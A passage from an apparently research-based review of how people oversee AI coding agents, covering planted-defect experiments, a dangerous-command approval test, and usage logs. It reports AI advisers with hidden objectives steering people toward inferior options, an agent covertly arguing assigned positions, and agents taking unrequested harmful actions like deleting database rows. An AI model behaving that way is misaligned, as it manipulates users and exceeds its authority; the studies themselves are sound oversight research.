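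Subject expertise helped, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. Python skill had a modest but statistically significant correlation with fixing defects (0.34). This would make sense if the main difficulty is choosing a test and reading its result, which people learn by programming but not by delegating work to an agent. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so they had less warning that they needed help.

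### Improvement between rounds

After seeing their first-round scores, participants fixed 51.4 percent of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8 percent in the first. The table breaks down this improvement.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made an extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a relevant risk | 18 | 22 |
| Produced revealing evidence | 15 | 20 |
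| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

People made extra checks just as often in both rounds, but the checks worked better in round 2. Participants with revealing evidence in front of them recognised the defect 11 times out of 15 in round 1 and 19 times out of 20 in round 2. They also seem to have aimed their checks better in round 2, though that improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. The increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty.

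Every participant received the feedback, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused the improvement. Practice with the tasks and the interface, or suspicion that the tasks contained traps, could have produced some of the improvement. Each participant also met the correct, silently defective and visibly faulty code in the same order in both rounds. Someone whose second solution had failed in round 1 might therefore have looked harder at the second one in round 2, which also had a silent defect. An experiment that gave results to only half of the participants would separate these explanations.

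People's confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Feedback apparently made them better at finding errors without making them noticeably less sure of their work.

### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not make people more careful with the next task, although Dissanayake and colleagues had also expected it to. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it.

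The timing may have mattered, though. As described earlier, people fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. (These add up to 13 of 35, one fewer than the overall figure of 40 percent implies, but the difference is too small to matter.) Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that a single success was enough to undo this.

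That explanation fits the older idea of complacency, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If the extra alertness had only worn off, people should have found about 39 percent of defects, as they did before the failure, but they found 9 percent. Either one success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, which would be surprising, or chance and the mix of tasks contributed. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and two or three more fixes among them would have made the result much less striking.

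### Judging an AI's assertions

One proposed way to reduce the work of checking is to have the AI write assertions, short lines of code that raise an error if a program's result doesn't meet a given condition. A developer could then review the assertions instead of the whole program. This only helps if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with one assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right. Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. Their judgements still carried some information,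 because they accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones.

They did worst on a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 percent of the people who saw it noticed the error, whereas 92 percent of those who saw the correct version recognised it as correct. As with the timetable, the error appeared only in a case that readers had to think of themselves.

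Confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the judgement was right or wrong. But people spent longer when they caught an incorrect assertion (about 123 seconds on average) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). A similar gap appeared in the coding-agent experiment, but participants judging assertions had nothing to repair, so their extra time can't have gone on fixing the error.

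Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Kaufman and colleagues expected accurate comments to help, but found no improvement over having no comment. Vague comments, which left out part of what the assertion required, made people less accurate than exact ones did. Vague comments also raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no comment. The maze experiments described earlier help explain this, because explanations there reduced over-reliance when they made an error easier to see. A comment that restates an assertion gives the reader something else to compare, but no new way to find the case where the assertion fails.

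In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They often compared the assertion with the function's description, clause by clause. This works well for spotting a missing requirement but poorly when every requirement seems to be there and one is subtly wrong. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and were wrong in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 38.

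Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy in the main experiment, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. One possible reason is that a skilled programmer can run suspicious code and learn from the result, while judging an assertion by reading it requires careful logical reasoning that matters less in ordinary programming. However, both studies relied on self-rated skill, and the earlier result comes from small groups of beginners and experts, so it is too early to conclude that expertise protects people in one kind of task but not the other.

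Kaufman and colleagues also did not compare AI-written assertions with human-written ones, so their results could mean that people trust AI too readily, or only that people find it harder to disprove a plausible false statement than to confirm a true one.

### The effort of checking

Checking code well takes effort, and two experiments have tried to measure how much. In one, Fan, Liu and colleagues had 60 people do three Python tasks and compared inline suggestions, a chat assistant, a more structured way of prompting, and no AI. The AI conditions all used the same model, so only the interface differed. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, AI assistance lowered workload, sped people up and made their code more accurate. But stress and fatigue could still rise from one task to the next, partly because of the burden of verifying the AI's output.

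Fan and colleagues estimated the burden of verification by combining several signs of it, including failed runs, the time until the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. This index does not distinguish good checking from difficulty, because someone who is stuck will also pause, rewrite and have failed runs. The researchers also did not assign people to heavier or lighter verification, so the link with fatigue could partly reflect tired people taking longer to verify. All the work took place in a single session, apart from a small check the next day.

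*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when the task was to understand existing code, across all code sizes and experience levels. The paper attributes this to participants having to manage the AI and compare its account with their own, in addition to understanding the code. Participants with more Java knowledge read code more efficiently by themselves, but using the AI took about as much extra attention for them as for everyone else.

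The two results are compatible. An assistant that writes code removes a large part of the job, so the total workload can fall even with some added checking. An assistant that explains code removes much less, because anyone verifying the explanation still has to read the code. Over-reliance seems most tempting in this second case, because reading only the explanation would easily save that effort.

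In the cost model, tiredness could lead people to stop checking even if their trust in the tool hasn't increased, but none of these experiments shows that this happens. Fan and colleagues measured stress and fatigue, but a study would also need to count missed errors late in a long session to show that tired programmers overlook more.

### Partners and assistants

People have always accepted some code from colleagues without fully understanding it, so a human partner is a useful comparison. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared human pairs with people using Copilot at Saarland University in Germany. Nineteen computer science students had 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Twelve worked in six pairs, and seven worked alone with Copilot while thinking aloud.

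The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which a student tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and noted how each one ended. An episode could end with the student understanding the answer or accepting it on trust, as in the researchers' example "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The share of episodes that ended on trust was more than twice as high for students using Copilot as for students working in pairs.

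Accepting a suggestion on trust is not necessarily over-reliance. Welter and colleagues did not report whether the trusted suggestions were wrong, and trusting a correct one does no immediate harm. The format may also have exaggerated the difference. A student confused by a partner can ask a question and then say "I get it," but the version of Copilot in this study offered suggestions without a chat window. Students working alone also had less reason to say when they understood something. With only 13 sessions, a few trusting students could account for much of the gap.

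Human pairs lost track of what they were trying to find out in about one episode in eight, which almost never happened with Copilot. Copilot also reminded students of details they might have forgotten, such as saving a change to the database. Working with a human partner therefore seems to make people explain and question more, but also lose focus more often. This doesn't contradict the flight-simulator finding that pairs missed as many of an automated aid's errors as individuals did, because the second person in the simulator was there to help monitor a machine, whereas the partner in the Saarland study was the source of the advice.

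### From planted errors to real projects

In ordinary work, there is no record of the defects that nobody notices. Researchers can plant the same defect for a dozen people to measure how often they miss it, and watch what they do to learn why. Such experiments found that people often make checks that cannot reveal the error, which would have been very hard to learn from a log of accepted suggestions.

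The detection rates themselves generalize much less well. The overall rate of 39 percent depends on which six defects the researchers happened to write. It would be 46 percent without the timetable task and 32 percent without the billing task. Nobody knows how common each kind of defect is in real AI-written code, so researchers can't weight the tasks to match it.

Errors were also unusually common. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, as were about half of the assertions in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. The cost model predicts that people check more under those conditions than with a tool that is nearly always right. Other features of the experiments would tend to reduce checking. Nobody owned the code, a missed defect harmed no one, and at least one participant in the coding-agent study admitted making less effort because the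 tasks felt unimportant. It is unclear which influence is stronger, so the experiments could overstate or understate how many errors people miss at work.

In a real project, colleagues, automated tests or users may later catch an error that one person missed. But an agent's change may cover thousands of lines in a system that no single person fully understands, which makes it much harder to think of the right test than for one short function. These experiments also concern code that someone can still correct, unlike a dangerous command that takes effect as soon as a user approves it.

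The percentages are harder still to apply to newer models, which make fewer of the mistakes that Codex or GPT-3.5 made but whose remaining mistakes may be harder to find. If an agent gets 20 percent of tasks wrong and its users miss 61 percent of the errors, as they did in the coding-agent study, about 12 percent of all tasks end with a hidden defect. If a better agent gets only 5 percent wrong, but all of its errors are as subtle as the one in the timetable, which 11 out of 12 people missed, the figure is about 4.6 percent. Users would end up with fewer hidden defects but would miss a larger share of the agent's errors. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to collect errors that current agents make naturally in large projects and test whether people can find them.

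## Experiments on approving an agent's actions and following its advice

Coding agents ask for permission to run commands and recommend ways of doing the work. Records of ordinary use show how often people agree, but rarely which requests they should have refused. Two experiments published in 2026 avoided this problem. Both came from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In one, researchers planted a dangerous request among ordinary ones. In the other, they decided by coin flip what the agent would recommend, so they could measure its influence even where neither option was wrong.

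### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

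The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, about 11.6 to 15.8 percent). The interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part, not for how much the test differs from real work.

Approving the command was over-reliance in most cases, because the command was on the screen and would have taken a few seconds to read. It wasn't if a tester read the command but didn't understand what it would do. Anthropic gave no reading times or reasons for approval, so we can't tell which testers never read the command and which read it and misjudged it.

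The programmers who looked for silent defects in an agent's code fixed 39 percent of them, a better result than that of the testers in Anthropic's test. Their task was harder, because they had to think of a test that would expose a defect, while the testers only had to read. One likely reason for the difference in results is that most of the agent's solutions in the earlier experiment were faulty, whereas each tester saw only one planted command in a whole session. Real dangers are probably even rarer, so Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary work in this respect.

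### The decline during a session

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that people check less as they handle more prompts, because the researchers knew which prompt was dangerous and how many prompts the tester had already handled.

Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group. If the rate fell steadily between the earlier and later groups, the later group had at most about 300 people, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6 percent. With 300 people, the confidence interval around 5 percent would run from about 3 to 8 percent, well below 17 percent. With only 40 people, it would run from about 1 to 17 percent, and chance might explain much of the decline.

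A more serious problem is that people who reach 50 prompts may differ from the rest. Someone who approves everything gets through prompts faster than someone who reads each one. Suppose half the testers are careful and always catch 30 percent of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and always catch 5 percent. Early in the session, when both groups are present, the overall rate is 17.5 percent. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the rate at that point is 5 percent. The figures would look just like Anthropic's, even though no tester had become less careful.

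Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment could not measure whether the same person became less careful over time. A better design would give everyone the same number of prompts and randomize when the dangerous one appears. Anthropic did not say how the vendor chose when to show it.

If the decline is real, the testers may have become tired, or complacent like the people in the flight-simulator studies who had other work to do. They may also have concluded that the prompts were safe, but 50 harmless prompts are weak evidence for that. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing 50 harmless ones in a row, so a user who assumed that rate at the start has almost no reason to revise it. The testers may also have learned that approving quickly in a test environment had no bad consequences for them.

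However, handling many prompts cannot be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands. They approved about five out of six even early in the session.

### What the testers had at stake

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files or customers of their own to protect. In the cost model, L (the loss if an error passes) was therefore close to zero for them, apart from any wish to do well in the evaluation. People protecting their own work might well catch more errors, since a larger bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. They would also know more about that work than a tester who has never seen the files before. A developer, for example, may recognise at once that a command deletes the only copy of something.

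Real work could also make people less careful. A developer who has used an agent for a year may have approved thousands of harmless prompts, and may be reading email while the agent runs. The experiment does not show which influences are stronger, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, as the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The count of 143 may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want details the article leaves out, such as the list of commands and who chose them.

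### People and the automated check

Unlike a plain auto-approve setting, auto mode uses a classifier to sort each action as safe or risky before it runs. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands the testers saw, or 89 percent, and this rate did not change as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
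|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers may have been less motivated than people working on their own projects, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if people working on their own projects caught four times as many of these commands, they would still catch only 54 percent.

The testers also added little to the automated check. They blocked 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps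 does not keep them safe. He also noted that auto mode would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous actions.

But these figures cover only dangerous commands. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment, so the comparison is incomplete. The test would also favour the classifier if most of the commands were irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, because Anthropic designed the classifier to block such actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

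### An agent with a randomly chosen opinion

An agent influences a project mostly through ordinary suggestions about how to do the work, many of which have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something has.

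The analysts worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, whose board had to decide whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for farms. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent but had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before producing an estimate.

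| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare productivity directly, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to weight farms | Count each farm equally | Count larger producers more |

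A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, with a fifth flip for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the paper, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

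On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. The agent's preference was random, so if it had no influence, analysts would be expected to match it 50 percent of the time, whatever they would have chosen alone.

An agreement rate of 86 percent can be turned into an estimate of how many choices the agent settled. Suppose that in a share f of decisions the analyst takes whichever side the agent favours, and in the rest the analyst chooses as they would have done anyway. Half of those independent choices will match the agent's side by luck, so

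f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86, which gives f = 0.72.

On this reading, the coin flip determined 72 percent of the choices, assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.

### The registered estimates

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four quantities that they planned to estimate. Each is a difference in percentage points caused by the agent's position.

| Quantity | Effect | p-value |
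|---|---|---|
| Choosing a given option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Making a given final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The effects on the final recommendation and on conflicting recommendations were not statistically significant. Because each analyst made only one recommendation, the results are still compatible with effects large enough to matter. Conflicting recommendations are the closest the trial comes to measuring mistakes, since an analyst who estimates a gain well below the board's threshold but still recommends expansion has contradicted their own analysis. The trial does not establish that the agent caused such contradictions.

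The last row covers analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, which implies that about 7 percent switched when it agreed. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst took one, so these cases were a minority. Much of the agent's influence therefore came from giving its position first to people who may not have had an opinion yet.

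KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result, and it protects less well once data are coming in. A flexible analysis seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect of a coin flip. It could more easily have made the smaller estimates significant, but the researchers reported those as non-significant.

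The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an analysis outside the four registered ones, a rule fitted to the coin flips for the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A rule fitted to so few people can be less accurate on new ones, but indirect influence is plausible because, according to 新智元, each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points.

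In an invented example, the estimate is 6 percent if the analyst takes the first option in every row, and each switch to the second option lowers it by 1.5 points. If the analyst makes the four choices by coin flip, the estimate has a 5 in 16 chance of being above the board's range of 3 to 4 percent, and the same chance of being below it. The same data could therefore support either expanding or discontinuing the service, depending on the flips.

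### Deference without error

The analysts showed deference: they accepted the agent's preference on a choice that was theirs to make. None of this is over-reliance, because no check can show that the agent's choice is wrong when both options are defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that research on over-reliance normally assumes a right answer.

An individual analyst who sees little difference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests, and may reasonably do so to save time. But the board's decision may depend on a choice that nobody seriously considered. In the cost model, this is a loss to someone other than the person deciding whether to check.

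Ordinary review is unlikely to find the problem either. Stephen Turner, who writes a newsletter on data science, argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that an analysis can look sound, with correct code and calculations, and still depend heavily on judgement calls its author barely considered. To find these choices, a reviewer would have to ask what else the analyst could have done and whether the result would change. In 39 percent of decisions in the trial, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

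The researchers had told the agent to take sides, so 86 percent may overstate the influence of an agent without such instructions. But KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side still chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many analysts deferred to that agent as these analysts did, their results would agree, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Analysts working without the agent would probably make more varied choices, which would reveal how much the result depended on those choices.

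The trial also had no group that received one-sided advice from a human colleague. People often shift their views towards the first proposal they hear, so the result may have more to do with getting an early, well-argued suggestion than with AI. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An agent that presented both sides might have had much less influence, but testing that would require another group.

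### How the analysts explained their choices

When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so confusion about what they had done does not fully explain these results.

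The analysts may have been aware of the agent's influence despite these answers. They were asked why a method was suitable, and people often answer that kind of question without saying where they learned the reason. Some of the arguments were probably standard ones that the analysts already knew. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they just went along with it.

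The answers show that a written justification is weak evidence of independent judgement. Analysts who always sided with the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, so confidence was no more informative than in the earlier experiments on code.

### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The same trial contains evidence in favour of working with the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, serious flaws in method or code affected 55 percent of the analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

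Only 11 analysts worked without AI, so these percentages correspond to 6 of 11 and 3 of 50. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with so few analysts. But the 11 chose to work without AI and were not randomly assigned. They may have been less familiar with current tools or less practised at this kind of analysis, and either could explain some of the difference in flaws. The comparison is consistent with a large benefit from the agent but does not show how much of the difference the agent caused.

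If the agent did prevent flaws, analysts had good reason to rely on its code, and that may have made them more willing to accept its preferences too. But writing calculations reliably doesn't make an agent a better judge of what a farming cooperative should value. An analyst could sensibly accept its code after a quick check and still take time to decide whether to count each farm equally.

### Bad advice and the value of expertise

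People also follow AI advisers designed to promote worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI. One option best met the stated constraints, but some of the AIs had a hidden objective to promote an inferior one. These AIs raised preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 percent of people still called these AIs helpful.

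The effect was larger in the analyst trial, at 72 points, but the tasks differ too much to show that people defer more when both options are defensible. The analysts chose between two options, often without a prior opinion, while the people in the other experiment rated four options before the AI gave advice. The analyst trial provides evidence that an agent can determine what people choose even when its advice is honest and contains no mistakes.

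Expertise seems to help in some studies and not in others. This may be because an expert's knowledge can expose an invalid solution but gives no warning when the agent recommends one of two sound methods. In the analyst trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, most of the analysts were well qualified and nearly everyone followed the agent most of the time, so a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test, in which a solution could be invalid. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished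 less of the test.

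## Records of real use: approvals, interruptions and reviews

Companies that run AI tools have records of millions of sessions in which people worked on their own projects. The records cover months of use, so unlike a single laboratory session, they can show how behaviour differs between new and long-time users. But they rarely show which outputs were wrong, so it is hard to tell whether people checked enough. Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which is studying its own products.

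### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced people in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

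People may check less as they get used to the tool. Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so anyone using auto-approve had chosen to let commands run without seeing them first.

Anthropic favours a different interpretation, that people replace one kind of oversight with another. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who auto-approve can watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

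Some of the rise in interruptions would come from the shift to auto-approve alone. Suppose users at every experience level interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each action and 21 percent when they auto-approve. If auto-approve goes from 20 to 40 percent of turns, the overall interruption rate goes from 5 to 9 percent. The real gap between the two settings is probably smaller, so experienced users may well interrupt more often even under the same setting. They might be watching more closely or, as Anthropic notes, attempting harder tasks.

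Many interruptions have little to do with checking. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because people whose reliance is calibrated should intervene less as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's assessment.

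It is also unclear whether people's habits change as they use the agent longer or whether those who keep using it differ from those who stop. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These frequent users may have liked auto-approve from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have left. Habits do seem to differ between people. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found, in records from a code completion tool, that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted a larger share before.

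*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because new developers kept joining and the researchers tracked the rate by date rather than by how long each developer had used Claude Code.

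The same users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some themselves. People who leave the coding to an agent are evidently not passive. But the count includes changes of mind and complaints about obvious crashes, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

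### Data that would separate the two readings

To find out whether watching has replaced approving, researchers would need to know which actions someone should have stopped. They could draw a random sample of sessions, have independent reviewers mark the harmful actions, and compare the share of those actions that new and experienced users stopped under each setting. If experienced users with auto-approve stopped as large a share as new users who answered prompts, Anthropic's reading would be right. If they stopped a much smaller share, the extra interruptions would not have made up for the lost approvals.

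Refusing a prompt prevents the action, but an interruption may come after the agent has deleted a file, so researchers should count only interruptions that came early enough to prevent the harm. They could also record whether the agent's window was visible at the time. Following the same people from their first session would show whether their behavior changed, and randomly assigning the setting would show how much of the change it caused.

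### Permission prompts, plans and allow-rules

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic reported 97 percent, so the share refused had fallen by more than half, from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer unreasonable requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

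Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex. The example of the thousand prompts showed that an approval rate can't establish this. The experiment with the planted dangerous command is better evidence.

People respond very differently to plans. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in interruptions. Finishing a plan made up 0.1 percent of the agent's actions, but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption.

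The cost model could explain this. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so it takes much less effort to read than dozens of commands, and an early objection can save hours of wasted work. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it made them realise what they wanted.

People probably do read plans more carefully than prompts, but the two rejection rates exaggerate the difference because a plan covers many actions. Suppose someone objects to 3 percent of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains one. If the objections are independent, this person will reject 39 percent of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> = 0.39) without examining any step more closely than usual.

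Many users avoid approval prompts by writing allow-rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A narrow rule might allow only a program that formats code. But 5 percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as one that allows any Python program. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing any shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched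 off.

Allow-rules also distort the approval rate. Suppose a user refuses 3 of 100 prompts and then writes a rule that automatically approves 50 of the harmless ones. The user now refuses 3 of 50, so the approval rate falls from 97 to 94 percent even though they are no more careful. A broad rule could also approve requests the user would have refused, which would raise the rate.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade the severity of any harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

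This suggests that manual approval often fails to stop serious harm, but not always because someone carelessly approved a harmful command. A broad allow-rule could have let the command through without a prompt. Flagged sessions are also not a random sample, and the safety system may flag different kinds of work in the two modes.

### Checks that leave no trace in a chat

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. A model recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced a finished item such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

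| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a finished item |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |

People who wanted a finished item gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as though it needs no checking. That would be concerning, because a neat layout is no evidence that the contents are right.

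But the conversations leave out much of the checking people do. Users may compare an answer with what they already know, or show a document to a colleague. A user can also run a program Claude wrote, see that it works and close the chat, while someone who asked a history question is more likely to ask a follow-up question about the evidence, which the chat records. Conversations about code could therefore contain fewer visible checks even if programmers checked just as much. Some tasks, such as designing a web page, may also involve few facts to check.

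A visible check may also achieve little. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) found in 11,579 coding sessions that developers handed work such as comprehension and validation to the agent. Asking an agent to check its own code counts as checking, but in the experiment with silent defects, general requests to do so rarely exposed the error.

People who have used Claude longer tend to be more engaged in ordinary chat, which at first looks like the opposite of the auto-approve result. Anthropic's *Economic Index report: Learning curves* (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier worked through more revisions with Claude and were less likely to hand over a task outright. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks.

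Early users may have been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have left. Claude also judged success from the conversation, so a user who happily accepted a wrong answer could count as a success. The higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that people learn to check better. But the contrast with auto-approve suggests that longer use has no single effect on oversight, since the same person can revise an essay line by line in a chat and let an agent run commands unattended.

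### What subject expertise changes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not in programming generally. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a bookkeeping script if they know exactly which rules it must follow and notice when it mishandles the end of a month.

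Experts delegated more work at a time. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. Novices were also less successful, especially after an error occurred, a test failed or they became frustrated.

| Outcome | Novice | More expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Success with firm evidence, after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
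| At least partial success, after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, among other factors. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. When the session produced code, people in software jobs did only slightly better than others, with firm evidence of success in 34 percent of their sessions, compared with 29 percent.

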